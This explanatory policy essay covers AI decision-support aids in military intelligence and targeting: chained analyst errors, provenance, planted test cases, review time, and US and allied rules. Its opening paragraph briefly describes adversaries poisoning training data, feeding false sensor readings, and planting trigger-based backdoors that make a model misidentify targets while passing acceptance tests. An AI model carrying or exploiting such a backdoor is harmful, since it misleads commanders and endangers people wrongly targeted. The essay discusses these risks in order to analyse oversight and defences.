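Enemies can also target the software itself. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes enemies corrupting the data from which a model learns or feeding it false sensor readings during operations. Someone could also tamper with a model so that it misidentifies targets only when a chosen trigger appears, which ordinary acceptance tests would probably miss. Researchers have produced failures of these kinds in experiments.

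Adding a person helps more against some of these tricks than others. A pattern that fools only image-recognition software may look absurd to anyone who sees the picture, but a good inflatable tank can fool both the software and the person. Their accidental errors may therefore be fairly independent, while the errors an enemy designs may be closely correlated. Testing this would require a team that knows how the aid works and tries to deceive the analyst using it.

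### Assessments that pass through several hands

A commander usually reads the last report in a chain. Suppose one analyst is 80% sure that an intercepted voice belongs to the commander of a missile unit. A second analyst assumes this is correct and is 80% sure that the speaker is ordering launch preparations. A third assumes both judgements are correct and is 80% sure that the preparations mean an attack. The final report may well give 80%, although the chance that the whole chain is right is about 51%.

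Any of these analysts may have used a machine. In the experiments on machine advice, people knew which advice came from the machine, but the last reader in a chain may not know, as apparently happened with the mistaken report about a Chinese ship.

People in the chain also seldom learn whether they were right. An inspection after a strike can reveal a false alarm, but nobody inspects a building that analysts wrongly cleared, so misses go undetected. Even the feedback from a strike can be wrong. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, military leaders defended it for more than two weeks before admitting the mistake. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site, investigators could later reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. They could not do that if a machine had chosen the target in a way nobody could trace.

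### Design measures and the evidence for them

A table of indicators with links to the original reports has fairly good support, at least for the table itself. Tabulation made threat events easier to weigh in the 1985 experiment, and the Navy's display helped experienced crews notice critical contacts sooner. Aids that leave the last step to the person have also tended to do less harm when they fail. None of these experiments shows that busy analysts would open the links. In fusion, the table should count sources as well as reports, so that analysts don't mistake three reports from one informer for independent confirmation.

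Research strongly supports letting a machine combine the evidence when the weights come from records. In the comparisons by Grove and Meehl, formulas almost always matched or beat experts, but the outcomes recurred often enough for someone to work out a formula. Blunt and colleagues note that in intelligence, tests can establish how often a sensor errs, while other figures depend entirely on an analyst's opinion.

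Some of these figures barely make sense. A submerged contact that isn't a submarine could be a whale, a wreck or a shoal of fish, and each gives a different signal, so "not a submarine" has no single likelihood. Splitting it into separate hypotheses solves that problem but requires many more estimates. With 25 items of evidence and 50 hypotheses, an analyst would have to supply 1,250 conditional probabilities and 50 starting probabilities.

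An aid that has to use guesses should show how much they affect its answer. If the base rate is 2% and the combined likelihood ratio could be anything from 5 to 50, the probability of an attack lies between about 9% and 50%, and a screen that shows only "30%" hides that range. Blunt and colleagues quote the statistician I. J. Good, who thought that people could give upper and lower limits for a probability but not an exact value. The experiments on displaying a machine's confidence give only modest grounds for hope that analysts diagnose better with a range than with one figure.

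The evidence on having people record their own estimate before seeing the aid's advice is mixed, since they may think harder but may also stick to what they have written. In fusion, the analyst's first estimate is also not independent of the aid if the aid has already chosen which 50 of 10,000 reports the analyst reads. The practice is easier to justify as a way to measure the aid's effect. With estimates from before and after the advice, an organisation can count how often the aid corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

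Provenance is the record of where a claim came from. For a fused report, it should include the original source, the date of the information, any AI model involved, and whether a person has read the original. The main evidence for giving readers this record comes from cases such as the school in Minab, where an old classification was treated as current intelligence. There is little experimental evidence, and adding "Verify" to prompts did not help the students in the flight task. The record may be more useful before the report reaches the reader, because neither people nor software can detect double counting without knowing the original sources.

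The Pentagon already requires something similar for computer code. Under an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified input and record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the National Archives has told agencies to keep AI outputs as records when they rely on them for decisions. An archived record helps investigators afterwards but doesn't help the officer who has to act on the report.

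Airport security offers a model for inserting test cases with known answers. Its X-ray software can add images of fictional weapons to scans of real bags and then show the screener whether they caught them. Planting threats also makes targets more common, and people miss a smaller share of targets when they are common. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), found that people searching simulated baggage missed 30% of targets when 1% of the images contained one, but only 7% when half did. Planted threats may therefore make analysts readier to report real ones, and a score from a session with many planted threats will exaggerate how well analysts do on an ordinary day.

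The evidence that planted cases would improve intelligence analysis is indirect, but there is a strong argument for using them to measure analysts' performance, because real attacks are too rare to provide enough data. Many planted cases are needed, since an analyst who catches 18 of 20 could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The aid should be wrong in some of them, and they must never reach a commander as real reports. In 1979, a training scenario appeared on American warning screens as if it were a real attack.

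The best-supported measure is to score people using the tool rather than the tool alone. In laboratories and hospitals, people using an accurate tool have repeatedly done worse than the tool did by itself. Buyers who compare only the tools' accuracy can also choose the wrong one. Suppose tool A is right in 90% of cases and its users correct a tenth of its errors, while tool B is right in 85% but shows its sources clearly enough that users correct half of its errors. If users never reject a right answer, they will be right in 91% of cases with A and 92.5% with B, even though A is more accurate alone.

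### Volume, speed and the time to check

The strongest argument for AI support is the volume of reports. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, sees AI's value in making messy data usable and relieving people of mental work. If 10,000 reports arrive in a day, only one matters, and analysts read 500 at random, they have a 5% chance of seeing it. A filter that puts such reports in its top 500 four times out of five raises that chance to 80%. Analysts don't choose at random, so the real gain would be smaller, but even a mediocre filter may be better than none.

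Consistency is another benefit. Blunt and colleagues argued that a formal method of "bookkeeping" makes an analyst more likely to weigh all the relevant evidence in the same way each time. A shared model can be consistently wrong, though, and a fault in one that every command uses will affect them all at once, unlike a single analyst's misunderstanding.

Military planners prioritise speed. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, predicts that AI will "increase the tempo of operations", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in June that new AI tools would give commanders faster access to better information, with human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

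Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026: *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This assumes that one team makes them all, one after another. Fifty teams working in parallel would have 72 minutes for each decision, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before. How long a reviewer spends on each target and what they look at matter more than this average, but the Pentagon has published neither.

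Kahn agrees with the critics that a "human in the loop" gives a false sense of security, but she doesn't think more human control is always the answer. Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer does better without them. Engineers can check that computer against thousands of launches, but they have no comparable record for a machine that infers an enemy's intentions, and an enemy, unlike an aircraft, may change its behaviour to deceive the machine. Kahn's other remedies of testing, training and better design apply to both kinds of machine.

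The War on the Rocks article proposes using some of AI's speed for oversight, by having a second AI constantly challenge the first one's recommendations. This could work well against reasoning errors, but it would do little about an outdated record if both systems read the same database.

Military commanders have also urged caution. Admiral Frank Bradley heads Special Operations Command, whose analyst produced the report on the Chinese ship. He told a conference that troops must be very careful about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The disagreement is partly about what happens to the time AI saves. Speed can improve diagnosis if that time goes into checking, but if it goes into more targets, each one may get less scrutiny than before.

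### What the rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons largely leaves out fusion aids. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last revised in January 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it applies only to weapon systems. It therefore covers software that picks out targets inside a weapon, but generally not similar software at a headquarters.

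Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support. They would make one named person accountable for each engagement and require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully. The accountability rule would at least establish who answers for a mistake. Requiring careful review is less promising, since similar instructions barely helped the students in the flight task.

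On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary with concerns that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) discussed it in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and Oliverio still cited the 2023 version in mid-September.

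The memorandum itself covers AI throughout national security, including intelligence. It orders standard methods for testing AI systems and a curriculum for training the people who use them, both within 120 days. But it treats these as separate tasks, and it defines reliability as the ability of a system to perform as required. A system could meet that definition while its users got worse at diagnosis. (A classified annex may say more.)

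The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims for an "AI-first" force. It calls for giving the military new commercial models within 30 days of public release and lists testing and certification among the obstacles to fast adoption. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) describes a letter in which Democratic lawmakers expressed concern that the department had put adoption ahead of effective governance.

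Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the analytic standards for finished intelligence from American agencies. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain uncertainty, and distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. The directive also assigns probability ranges to words, such as 55% to 80% for "likely". Concealing a chatbot's part in the analysis would seem to break the rule on methods, although the directive dates from 2015 and was not written with chatbots in mind.

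Allied standards use similar language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's requirement for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These phrases make people responsible for the outcome but set no standard for how accurate their judgement must be.

| Rule | Does it apply to a fusion aid? | Testing or review |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon system | Verification of hardware and software, and realistic operational tests |
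| NSPM-11 | Yes | Standard methods for testing AI systems |
| January 2026 AI strategy | Yes | Faster testing and approval |
| Directive 203 | Yes, through the finished report | Reviews of reports against the analytic standards |
| NATO principles | Yes | Testing of AI applications throughout their life |

None of the public versions of these rules requires an organisation to measure how accurately people diagnose with and without an aid. Realistic operational tests of weapons normally include the operators, so they could supply these figures, but tools outside Directive 3000.09 do not have to undergo such tests. Congress has ordered a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, which could fill the gap if it also covered the people using them.

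The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law for military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise such judgement. The bill doesn't explain what that judgement would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. An officer could claim to have exercised it whether they read the original reports before approving a target or only glanced at a score.
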